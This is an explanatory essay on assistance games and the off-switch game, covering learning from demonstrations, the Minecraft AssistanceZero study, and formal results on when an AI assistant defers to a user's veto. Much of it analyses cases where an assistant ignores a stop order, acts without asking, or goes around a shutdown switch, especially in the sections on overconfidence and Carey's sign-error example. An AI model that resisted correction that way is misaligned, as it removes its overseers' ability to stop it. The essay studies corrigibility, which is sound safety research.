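If an assistant learns from what the user does, the user has a reason to choose her actions partly to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

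Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she maximizes the value of her own work, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of her own work by 0.02 but raises the total by about 4.1.

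When both players act optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators ignore the robot in this way and do the task efficiently, as experts would. So acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects it.

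They tested this with simulated humans on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The human steered first, then the robot started from a random place and acted on the reward it had inferred. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed, so the robot learned where that spot was but little about the other areas. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, whether the reward had 3 or 10 features. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately reliable demonstrator. The robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and it can't distinguish between the many rewards that would produce the same path if it expects a perfect demonstrator.

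The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few users do. But people who work with an assistant for a while are likely to learn some of this, and they may start to exaggerate or simplify their behaviour to help it. An assistant that takes this behaviour literally will misread it. Malik and colleagues found that the human also taught the robot in their larger games, where the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching and earned more reward for the human.

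### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game made of blocks. The building site is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. The goal is a house that only the human can see, taken from houses that people had built for an earlier study. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't.

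Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when good results tend to follow it. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the human was doing, so the clearest signal it received was that building loses points. After several changes, the assistant trained with PPO built up to 7.2% of the house. One change was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

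Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what it earns, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that takes in the history so far and estimates four things:

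- which actions are worth trying
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each block type is at each place in the finished house
- what the human will do next

To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it tries an assistant action, samples a human action from its predictions, and averages the reward over the houses it predicts the human might be building. It then favours the actions that earned high rewards. After a batch of play, the network is trained to better predict the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed, the true house and the human's actual moves. An added penalty keeps its goal predictions from swinging towards the most recent houses.

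AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when working with a simulated human trained to imitate people. Together they completed 79.8% of the house, while the simulated human alone completed 70.8%. The simulated human's block actions also fell from 200 to 158. The results were the same when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation when choosing each action.

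Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans, and the choice mattered a great deal. Two of them chose actions to maximise reward, one with some randomness, as in the usual noisily rational model. Both predicted real people's actions poorly, and they finished about 80% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Assistants trained with these two performed worst. Models that only imitated people (from 18 recorded sessions with five subjects) predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search came close to people on both measures and seemed to produce the best assistants. The theory often relies on noisy rationality to interpret what users do, so these results are awkward for it, although they come from one game.

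Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One, which resembled code autocompletion, learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the human's next action and acted when it was confident. They further trained the other to imitate an expert human assistant, much as chatbot developers do in the stage before RLHF. The best simulated human needed 245 block actions when working alone. The two imitation-trained assistants saved only four or five of these, while AssistanceZero reduced the number to 179 and built 26% of the house.

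In the human study, sixteen participants each built the same house five times. The first build was practice. They then built it alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, breaking the other wrong blocks after a participant had broken one or two.

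This is good evidence that it is possible to train a useful assistant in a game with a huge number of goals, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat today's usual training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline because they thought single moves, such as a step to the left, were too hard to judge. The second imitator learned from only nine expert sessions. The assistant also could not ask questions in words, so the study tested learning from actions and corrections but not check-ins.

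Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might apply to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. This setup would give the chatbot an incentive to ask clarifying questions, but also to exploit any errors in the simulated user or the judge.

### What the algorithms can guarantee

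AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good policy. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, offer guarantees for a simpler, repeated game. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure the pair's performance by its assistance regret:

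α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward actually earned)

For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their algorithms keep this regret from growing faster than roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions and on log T, that is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and the per-round figure keeps falling. In the long run, the human and assistant therefore earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal which policy she wants, the regret grows only as √T, which works out to 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

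The 63% comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The policy fixes one response to each human action, so the human picks the action-and-response pair that best fits her current preference. Each new pair adds less to a long menu than to a short one, and problems with such diminishing returns have good approximate solutions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share here unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

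In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' setup, the human must change her policy only rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly when she does. She keeps her changes rare by running an algorithm of her own, which real users won't do. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round, but in the original game the reward is hidden from it. On Friday evening it would have to receive an accurate score for the day. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The researchers show that learning runs into fundamental limits without that restriction. They leave longer tasks with one fixed preference, such as building a house, for future work.

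### Users who are still finding out

The participants in the Minecraft study saw their goal as a translucent blueprint on the screen. Users seldom have such a clear picture of what they want. Someone who asks for a free Friday may never have had one, and may find once she has it that she doesn't like it.

In the assistive bandit, a model from January 2019, a user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results which she prefers. The robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoyed it. One result, according to the retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, is that the robot can help only if her choices carry enough information about which option is best. The retrospective also lists the model's limits, which include unrealistic human policies and the lack of any environment beyond the options.

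*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* explains that the hidden state is much larger than in CIRL, because the robot now has to track what she has learned as well as what she would like. If she has visited three restaurants five times each, and every visit was either good or bad, there are 216 possible tallies of good visits, and the robot needs a belief over all of them. Check-ins also become less useful when she doesn't know the answer and can only guess, so the assistant may do better to suggest trying one free Friday and seeing how it goes.

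A user may also know what she wants and choose badly. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, Rohin Shah said that existing techniques for inferring rewards assumed people were optimal, which is clearly false. He described an attempt to learn people's biases with deep learning, since listing them all by hand seemed hopeless. But an assistant can't separate biases from rewards using behaviour alone. Somebody who always picks the best option under a reward R behaves like somebody who always picks the worst under −R. Similarly, a user who books early meetings and then skips them may value the meetings but oversleep, or she may dislike them but find it hard to say no. An assistant can estimate biases and rewards together, but it needs a further assumption to tell them apart, such as that she is usually close to rational, or that her biases are the same in tasks where it already knows her goal.

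Another approach is to help without inferring the reward. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) train an assistant to increase a person's ability to control her environment, which they propose for cases where the potential goals are numerous or hard to list. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists more recent papers on assisting people without inferring rewards and on training language-model agents to empower them. An assistant trained this way would probably not cancel the client call, since that closes off an option, but it would have little reason to decline the seven meetings the user asked it to remove.

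### Values without a common scale

All of these replies assume that the user has a true reward, even if she doesn't know it yet or acts on it badly. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that there is one. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function makes every pair of outcomes comparable. If Berlin was right, no such function can fully represent what people value, and an assistance game that estimates one assumes a common measure that these values often lack.

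Suppose the user can't rank the client call against her daughter's school play. If she valued them equally, an extra $50 for taking the call would make her choose it. For many people it wouldn't, so no pair of numbers can represent how they value the two options. An assistant that models her as noisily rational would see her choose differently from week to week, conclude that she values the two about equally, and accept the call for the extra $50.

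The usual technical reply is to keep several scores instead of one and discard only the options that are worse than another option on every score. Spizzirri agrees that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the assistant still has to pick one of the remaining options. It can weight the scores, which brings back the common measure, or choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a human, which he says doesn't scale. He adds that the human's decisions would still only be data about what the human chose, which can't establish what ought to happen.

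For a personal assistant, leaving the decision to the user seems a good answer. A conflict like the school play may come up once a week, and she will probably want to decide it herself. She can do so even if she had no hidden ranking beforehand. The assistant then has to treat her decision as settling the matter, not as a noisy measurement of something it might later know better than she does. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that stop updating, not to assistance games as such, and he accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. In an assistance game, the assistant keeps updating its belief about θ, but in the standard version θ itself never changes and nothing can be added to Θ.

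Spizzirri is more convincing about assistants that change the people they help. A user who has come to trust her assistant may approve plans she would have refused a year earlier, and the assistant may have earned that trust because trusting users are easier to assist. Standard assistance games cannot represent this. The objection is also stronger for systems that serve many people at once. In his example of content moderation, free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy repeatedly conflict, and there is no single user to ask.

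## Why an uncertain assistant would let the user stop it

Leaving a decision to the user works only if the assistant waits for her to decide. An assistant that plans well could get around her, for example by sending all eight cancellations at three in the morning. Even without a survival instinct, almost any objective gives it a reason to avoid interruption, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant that could get around the user has a reason not to.

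### Act, wait or switch off

The assistant has one plan in mind, which is worth U to the user. She knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It acts without giving her a chance to object, and she gets U.
- It proposes the plan and waits. If she lets it go ahead she gets U, and if she stops it she gets 0.
- It switches itself off, and she gets 0.

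Suppose she lets a plan go ahead whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. On Friday, she approves the cancellations if she wants a free day and vetoes them if she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Acting is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. The assistant's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options, here 7 − 1 = 6.

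A second way to get the 6 shows where it comes from. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the loss from a bad plan, which is 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average. Compared with switching off, waiting keeps the gain from a good plan, which is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The assistant has to measure waiting against its best alternative, so its incentive is the smaller of the two amounts:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

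Neither amount can be negative, so with such a user the assistant never does worse by waiting. If it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is the single best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem.

The theorem holds even for a confident assistant, but the incentive can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking outright is worth 10. Asking first is worth 18, because she says yes 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, and booking outright is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5.

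### Why lightning is different

The user's veto is valuable to the assistant because she uses it on bad plans. A power cut also stops the assistant, but it's as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one. If a power cut would stop the Friday plan half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while acting at once is worth 1. More generally, if chance alone determines whether the plan goes ahead, and it does so with probability p, waiting is worth p · E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, which the assistant can get without waiting.

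An assistant that models the user as a part of its environment that presses buttons at some fixed rate will treat her veto as just another button press. At best, it will be indifferent to her off switch, like the agent that Soares and colleagues designed. It has a positive reason to wait for her decision only if its model connects that decision with the value of the plan.

### What the argument assumes

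The argument that the assistant will wait has six premises:

1. The assistant values only the user's reward.
2. It is unsure what that reward is.
3. Her choice to approve or stop a plan tracks that reward.
4. She knows at least what the assistant knows about the plan.
5. Waiting is free.
6. Her choice is the assistant's only source of further information about the reward.

Some of these can fail a little without changing the assistant's decision, at least on Friday. Others matter much more.

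### An assistant with other aims

Suppose the assistant's objective also includes a bonus of b whenever a plan goes ahead, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for completing tasks. Under this objective, acting is worth 1 + b and waiting is worth 7 + 0.7b, because the user approves only 70% of the time. The assistant acts without waiting for her if b is more than 20, which is the harm the plan does in the bad case. A small bonus therefore does no damage on Friday, when the possible harm is large, but it would matter more where the possible harm is small.

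Nobody knows how to make sure that the bonus is small, though. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. Its own method for making agents corrigible, meaning that they let people stop or modify them, is meant to work with any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly builds deference into the assistant's utilities. One of the proposed terms depends on whether the off switch still works, that is, whether the assistant ends up off if it waits and the human replies "off". Both approaches add something close to the rule of obedience that the uncertainty argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

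The assistant's incentive to wait also depends on how it handles uncertainty about the user's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this incentive with a standard result about the value of information. In I. J. Good's 1967 version, someone who can learn something before making a decision, without giving anything up, never expects to do worse by learning it. Neth points out that Good's proof depends on the agent maximising expected utility and being certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them.

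The worst-case planner from Lavaland would leave the Friday calendar alone rather than act. If the user never makes mistakes, it scores waiting at 0, the same as switching off. But if there is any chance that she will approve the bad plan by accident, it scores waiting at −20 and switches itself off. This saves the client call, but she doesn't get her free Friday.

Neth argues that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and that a sensible agent would allow for faults in its own reasoning. If it gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situations. That defeats the guarantee, but those situations could be rare. A slight chance of a reasoning error would hardly outweigh an incentive of 6, although it might outweigh Rob's 0.5.

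### An assistant that is already sure

If the assistant is certain that the plan is worth +1, it has nothing to learn from the user. If she never errs, waiting for her decision is also worth +1, so the assistant is indifferent between waiting and acting. If she stops good plans by mistake 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9, so the assistant acts without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an assistant that is certain of the user's preferences will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

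Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study an assistant that learns its belief about what the user wants from data. The user first compares pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant estimates her utility function from these comparisons, then decides whether to go ahead with a new recipe, keep her current one or leave the choice to her. They prove that when her choices are noisy, the assistant defers only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough, because deferring must also be worth more than the alternatives.

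They then ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. An assistant that kept only the best-fitting utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, which follows from the theorem. Three others that kept an approximate probability distribution deferred in some cases, and they made similar decisions even though some of the approximations were much cruder than others. This similarity is the more useful result, since real systems can only approximate their uncertainty.

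Benavoli and colleagues also consider a user with several competing utilities that she can't combine into one. They expect the assistant to defer to her more often, because it has more to estimate and is therefore less sure.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) also raises difficulties for this approach. For example, an assistant can lose its uncertainty by learning everything it can, or it can start with a prior that makes it confident and wrong.

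### A user who makes mistakes

Suppose that the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. On Friday, waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

Acting is worth 1, so waiting is better as long as e, the chance that the user makes the wrong choice, is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A user who makes the wrong choice four times out of ten is still worth waiting for, because the assistant is very unsure and a mistake would do a lot of harm.

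The result is quite different for Rob's second hotel, where the same kind of error makes asking Alice worth 40.5 − 41e. That falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once e exceeds about 1.2%. The error could also come from a noisy channel, which Neth imagines sometimes turning "yes" into "no". If Rob misheard one answer in fifty, he would do better to book without asking. An assistant that is confident about a plan with little downside therefore gains from asking only if mistakes are very rare, even though the theorem still holds for a perfect user.

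Users may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this and show that five numbers determine what the assistant should do:

- the probability that the plan is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that the user chooses correctly if it is good
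- the probability that she chooses correctly if it is bad

If she stops the good Friday plan with probability e₁ and approves the bad one with probability e₂, waiting is worth 7 − 7e₁ − 6e₂. A user who approves everything without reading it has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1, so waiting is worth 1, the same as acting. If the user refuses everything, waiting is worth 0.

Players in game theory are rational by definition, so Wängberg and colleagues represent a user who makes mistakes as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model someone as minimising her own utility. The objection doesn't affect the calculation for Friday, because the only wrong choice is also the worst one. It would matter if the user could offer a correction as well as approve or refuse, because people who make a mistake don't usually pick the worst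 of three options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational user, who lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in inverse reward design. With β = 10, she stops a good plan for Friday 27% of the time and approves a bad one 12% of the time. She makes fewer mistakes with the bad plan because more is at stake. Waiting is worth about 4.4, and it stays better than acting until β reaches about 95, when she is choosing almost at random.

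### How uncertainty and user error trade off

Their second theorem gives the incentive for any user policy π that changes smoothly with U, provided that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

In this theorem, C is a correction, meaning that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. If μ is positive, the assistant expects the plan to be good, and a correction means that she stops it. If μ is negative, a correction means that she lets it go ahead. The term |μ| · Pr(C) is the expected loss from being overruled if corrections were independent of U, as they would be if lightning caused them.

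The other term is the benefit of waiting for a user whose choice depends on the plan's value, U. The slope π′(U) is how quickly her probability of approving the plan rises with U, and its average, E[π′(U)], measures how closely her choice depends on U. The variance σ² measures how unsure the assistant is about U. The term is the product of E[π′(U)] and σ², so it is zero if the assistant already knows the plan's value or if the user chooses at random. If she were more likely to stop better plans, the slope would be negative and the assistant would never have a reason to wait.

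The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves

σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[π(U)])

and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she stops the plan. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and the identity already gives the answer.

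The Friday belief has only two possible values, so it isn't normal. A normal belief with the same mean and variance has μ = 1 and σ² = 189. For a user whose errors are negligible, the first term is about 5.5 and the second is about 0.5. The incentive is 5.0, compared with 6 for the two-valued belief.

For a noisily rational user, the expected slope equals E[π(U) · (1 − π(U))] / β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when the assistant can't predict her answer. If she will almost certainly approve, or almost certainly refuse, the assistant has little to learn by asking. Dividing by β reduces the incentive further when her answers are mostly noise.

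Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ = 10, σ = 1 and the toddler randomly presses the switch half the time. Then the slope is 0, the probability of a correction is 0.5, and Δ is −5.

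It seems right for the car to ignore the toddler, but under the formula it also has almost no reason to wait for a competent adult. With μ = 10 and σ = 1, a plan would have to be ten standard deviations worse than the car expects to be bad. Waiting for even a perfect passenger therefore gains practically nothing, and waiting for one who errs once in a thousand trips makes the expected outcome worse. The car should ignore an adult only if its confidence is justified, which is an assumption built into the formula.

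Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that people are more likely to misjudge a plan with many steps and branches than a single action, so the assistant would have more reason to disregard the user's instructions as its plans become more complex. It could ask the user to judge only small, simple steps, which she would judge correctly more often, but then it would have to ask her far more questions.

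### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

In the original game, the user knows what she wants and everything the assistant knows. This could easily be false on Friday. If the client has just emailed to cancel the call and only the assistant has read the message, the user may veto the plan because she wants to protect a call that isn't going to happen.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see something that the other doesn't. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it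 is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs the code. If the user has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. Averaged over the four combinations, always asking is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

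The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth running on average, since it gains 3 or loses 1. When the code is modern, the user approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. This pair of policies has an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than any other pair's. The assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

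The assistant could also tell her which code it has. She would then approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, there is always a best pair of policies in which it waits every time. The same is true if she knows whatever the assistant knows, even if she doesn't know everything about the world. But if the assistant knows everything she knows, including what she wants, it never needs to wait.

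Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of the example, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the assistant always asks and she approves only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the pair does best when the assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B. She then refuses on 1.0 and approves otherwise, for an average of 4/3. She can infer from being asked that the code is type B, which she could not do if the assistant asked every time.

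Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less, and so can letting it send a few more messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. They also consider a user who doesn't think about why the assistant is asking. Information still has odd effects with such a user, and telling her more can even lower the payoff. An assistant that could choose what to show her might then have a reason to show her less.

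An assistant that skips the question earns the user a payoff of 7/4 instead of 1, so it isn't obvious that she should object. Garber and colleagues reply that this payoff may leave out part of what she cares about, and that avoiding her veto to increase it would then be worrying. They built these examples to prove that such cases exist, and leave open how often similar cases arise in practice. The file example suggests that the assistant should describe what it knows before it asks, if it can do so with little effort.

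### Other evidence, and other rounds

Even a small loss from waiting can change the result. On Friday, the assistant should wait for a perfect user as long as the loss from waiting is less than 6, while Rob should book the second hotel at once if the loss from asking is more than 0.5. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves preferences aside and studies when an agent should use limited human oversight.

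Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user's decision is the only evidence in the game. If there are other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Suppose that on Thursday the assistant blocks her veto and watches whether she sends the client an agenda, with the same probabilities as before. If it then cancels everything unless it sees an agenda, the plan is worth

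0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

This value of 4.4 is still less than the 7 the assistant gets by waiting for a perfect user. But waiting for a user who errs with probability e is worth 7 − 13e, which falls below 4.4 once e exceeds 0.2. The extra evidence has therefore lowered the error rate above which the assistant would bypass her from 46% to 20%. It could often do better by watching for the agenda and then asking her, unless her answers are too unreliable to improve on what it has already learned.

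The game also has only one round, so an assistant that switches off misses no later rounds. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. In the first round, the assistant proposes the bad action and the user tells it to switch off. The assistant correctly infers that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the user a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action but leaves the assistant running. If she still tells it to switch off, the assistant can infer that she doesn't want the other action either.

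A real interface would also need to distinguish between rejecting one plan and stopping the assistant altogether. If its only button is an off switch, the assistant can't tell which the user means, and it has an incentive to assume she is only rejecting the plan. Even the disobedient assistant in this example doesn't carry out the action she refused, which Freedman and Gleave take as a sign that deference may fail gracefully when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

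The theorems so far concern one assistant and one user. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether the willingness to accept oversight persists when several agents interact.

### How unsure should the assistant be?

The incentive to wait grows with uncertainty, so a designer might be tempted to make the assistant less sure than its evidence warrants. In the normal version of Friday, doubling the standard deviation while leaving the mean at 1 raises Δ from 5.0 to about 10.5, even though nothing about the user or her meetings has changed.

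Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who builds assistants for customers the designer has never met. Each customer gives the assistant a noisy estimate of how much a plan is worth to them, and the designer can program the assistant to treat this estimate as noisier than it is. In the researchers' calculations, customers got the most value when the assistant's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. Beyond that point, more uncertainty gave the assistant a stronger incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced.

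The customer's veto doesn't prevent this loss of value, because it only protects against a bad plan. The assistant still has to find a good one to propose, which requires taking the customer's estimate seriously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss was steeper when the assistant had more actions to choose from, so they expect human oversight to be harder to preserve as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent the assistant's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident assistant is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

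If the user can keep or drop each of eight meetings, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible Friday schedules. An assistant that ignored everything it knew about her would have to pick one more or less at random, and each time she vetoed its choice she would still have all eight meetings.

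## When the assistant is certain and wrong

An assistant uses its own probabilities to estimate the value of asking a question, so an error in those probabilities can remove its reason to ask. Suppose that users who type "clear my Friday" mean only the routine meetings 30% of the time, as before, but the assistant puts the figure at 2%. It estimates that cancelling everything is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 and that asking first is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, before counting the interruption. If interrupting the user has a value of −1, the 0.4 that asking seems to gain is too small to justify it, and the assistant cancels all eight meetings. At the true figure of 30%, cancelling is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the assistant's overconfidence leaves the user 5 worse off on average.

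The off-switch theorems still hold in this case. They describe what the assistant prefers given its belief, and the belief can be wrong.

### Nearly certain and completely certain

With these values, the assistant expects a question to gain 20q, where q is the probability it gives to the bad case (for any q up to one third). Asking loses 1, so the assistant asks only if q is above 0.05. Below that, the user loses the same 5 whether q is 0.04 or 0, but the difference can matter later. If an assistant at 0.02 sees the user send the client an agenda, Bayes' rule raises q to about 0.075. The assistant now expects a question to gain 1.5, so it asks. An assistant at 0 would stay at 0 whatever evidence it saw, because Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the probability of the evidence, so it never has a reason to ask.

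Overconfidence also changes how the assistant interprets an order to stop. Suppose she sees the cancellations going out and tells the assistant to stop, and the assistant expects users to get such decisions wrong one time in ten. If q was 0.3, her order raises it to 0.79 and the plan looks worth about −14, so the assistant stops willingly. If q was 0.02, her order raises it only to 0.16 and the plan still looks worth about +5. The assistant then concludes that she has probably made a mistake, and it carries on unless something forces it to stop.

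Agrawal and colleagues assume a noisily rational user and an assistant whose belief about a plan's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². They derive that the assistant waits only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where a larger β means the user makes more mistakes. In the version of Friday with a normally distributed belief and β = 10, the assistant waits if it expects the plan to be worth between −9.45 and +9.45, and it expects 1. If it gives the bad case a probability of 0.02, the mean rises to 9.4 and the variance falls from 189 to about 18. The range then shrinks to about ±0.9, which leaves the plan far outside it, so the assistant doesn't wait.

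### A sign error in the reward

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey considers an error in the reward formula rather than in a probability. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The assistant has the right formula with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a programmer has flipped a sign and the assistant uses 2 + 52θ instead.

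The faulty assistant expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it prefers this action either way and takes it whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and these cases alone contribute −2.5 to the human's average. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays. The assistant is properly unsure about θ throughout, but its mistake is about the formula.

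Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0 to the human, which becomes available once the assistant has started on the risky path.

| How the assistant treats shutdown | Assumption that fails | What the faulty assistant does | Can the human gain on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself | The true reward is among its candidates | It takes the order as evidence about θ and carries on | No |
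| Programmers hard-code it to obey | The same one, but the order no longer depends on it | It shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but there is a way around the switch | The order will reach it in time | It goes around | No |
| Hard-coded, with a large reward for shutdown | It values only what the human values | It shuts down, and so does a sound assistant | No, 0 |
| Hard-coded, with compensation for shutdown, and going around costs a little | As above | It shuts down | Yes |
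| Hard-coded, with compensation for shutdown, and going around pays a little | As above | It goes around | No |

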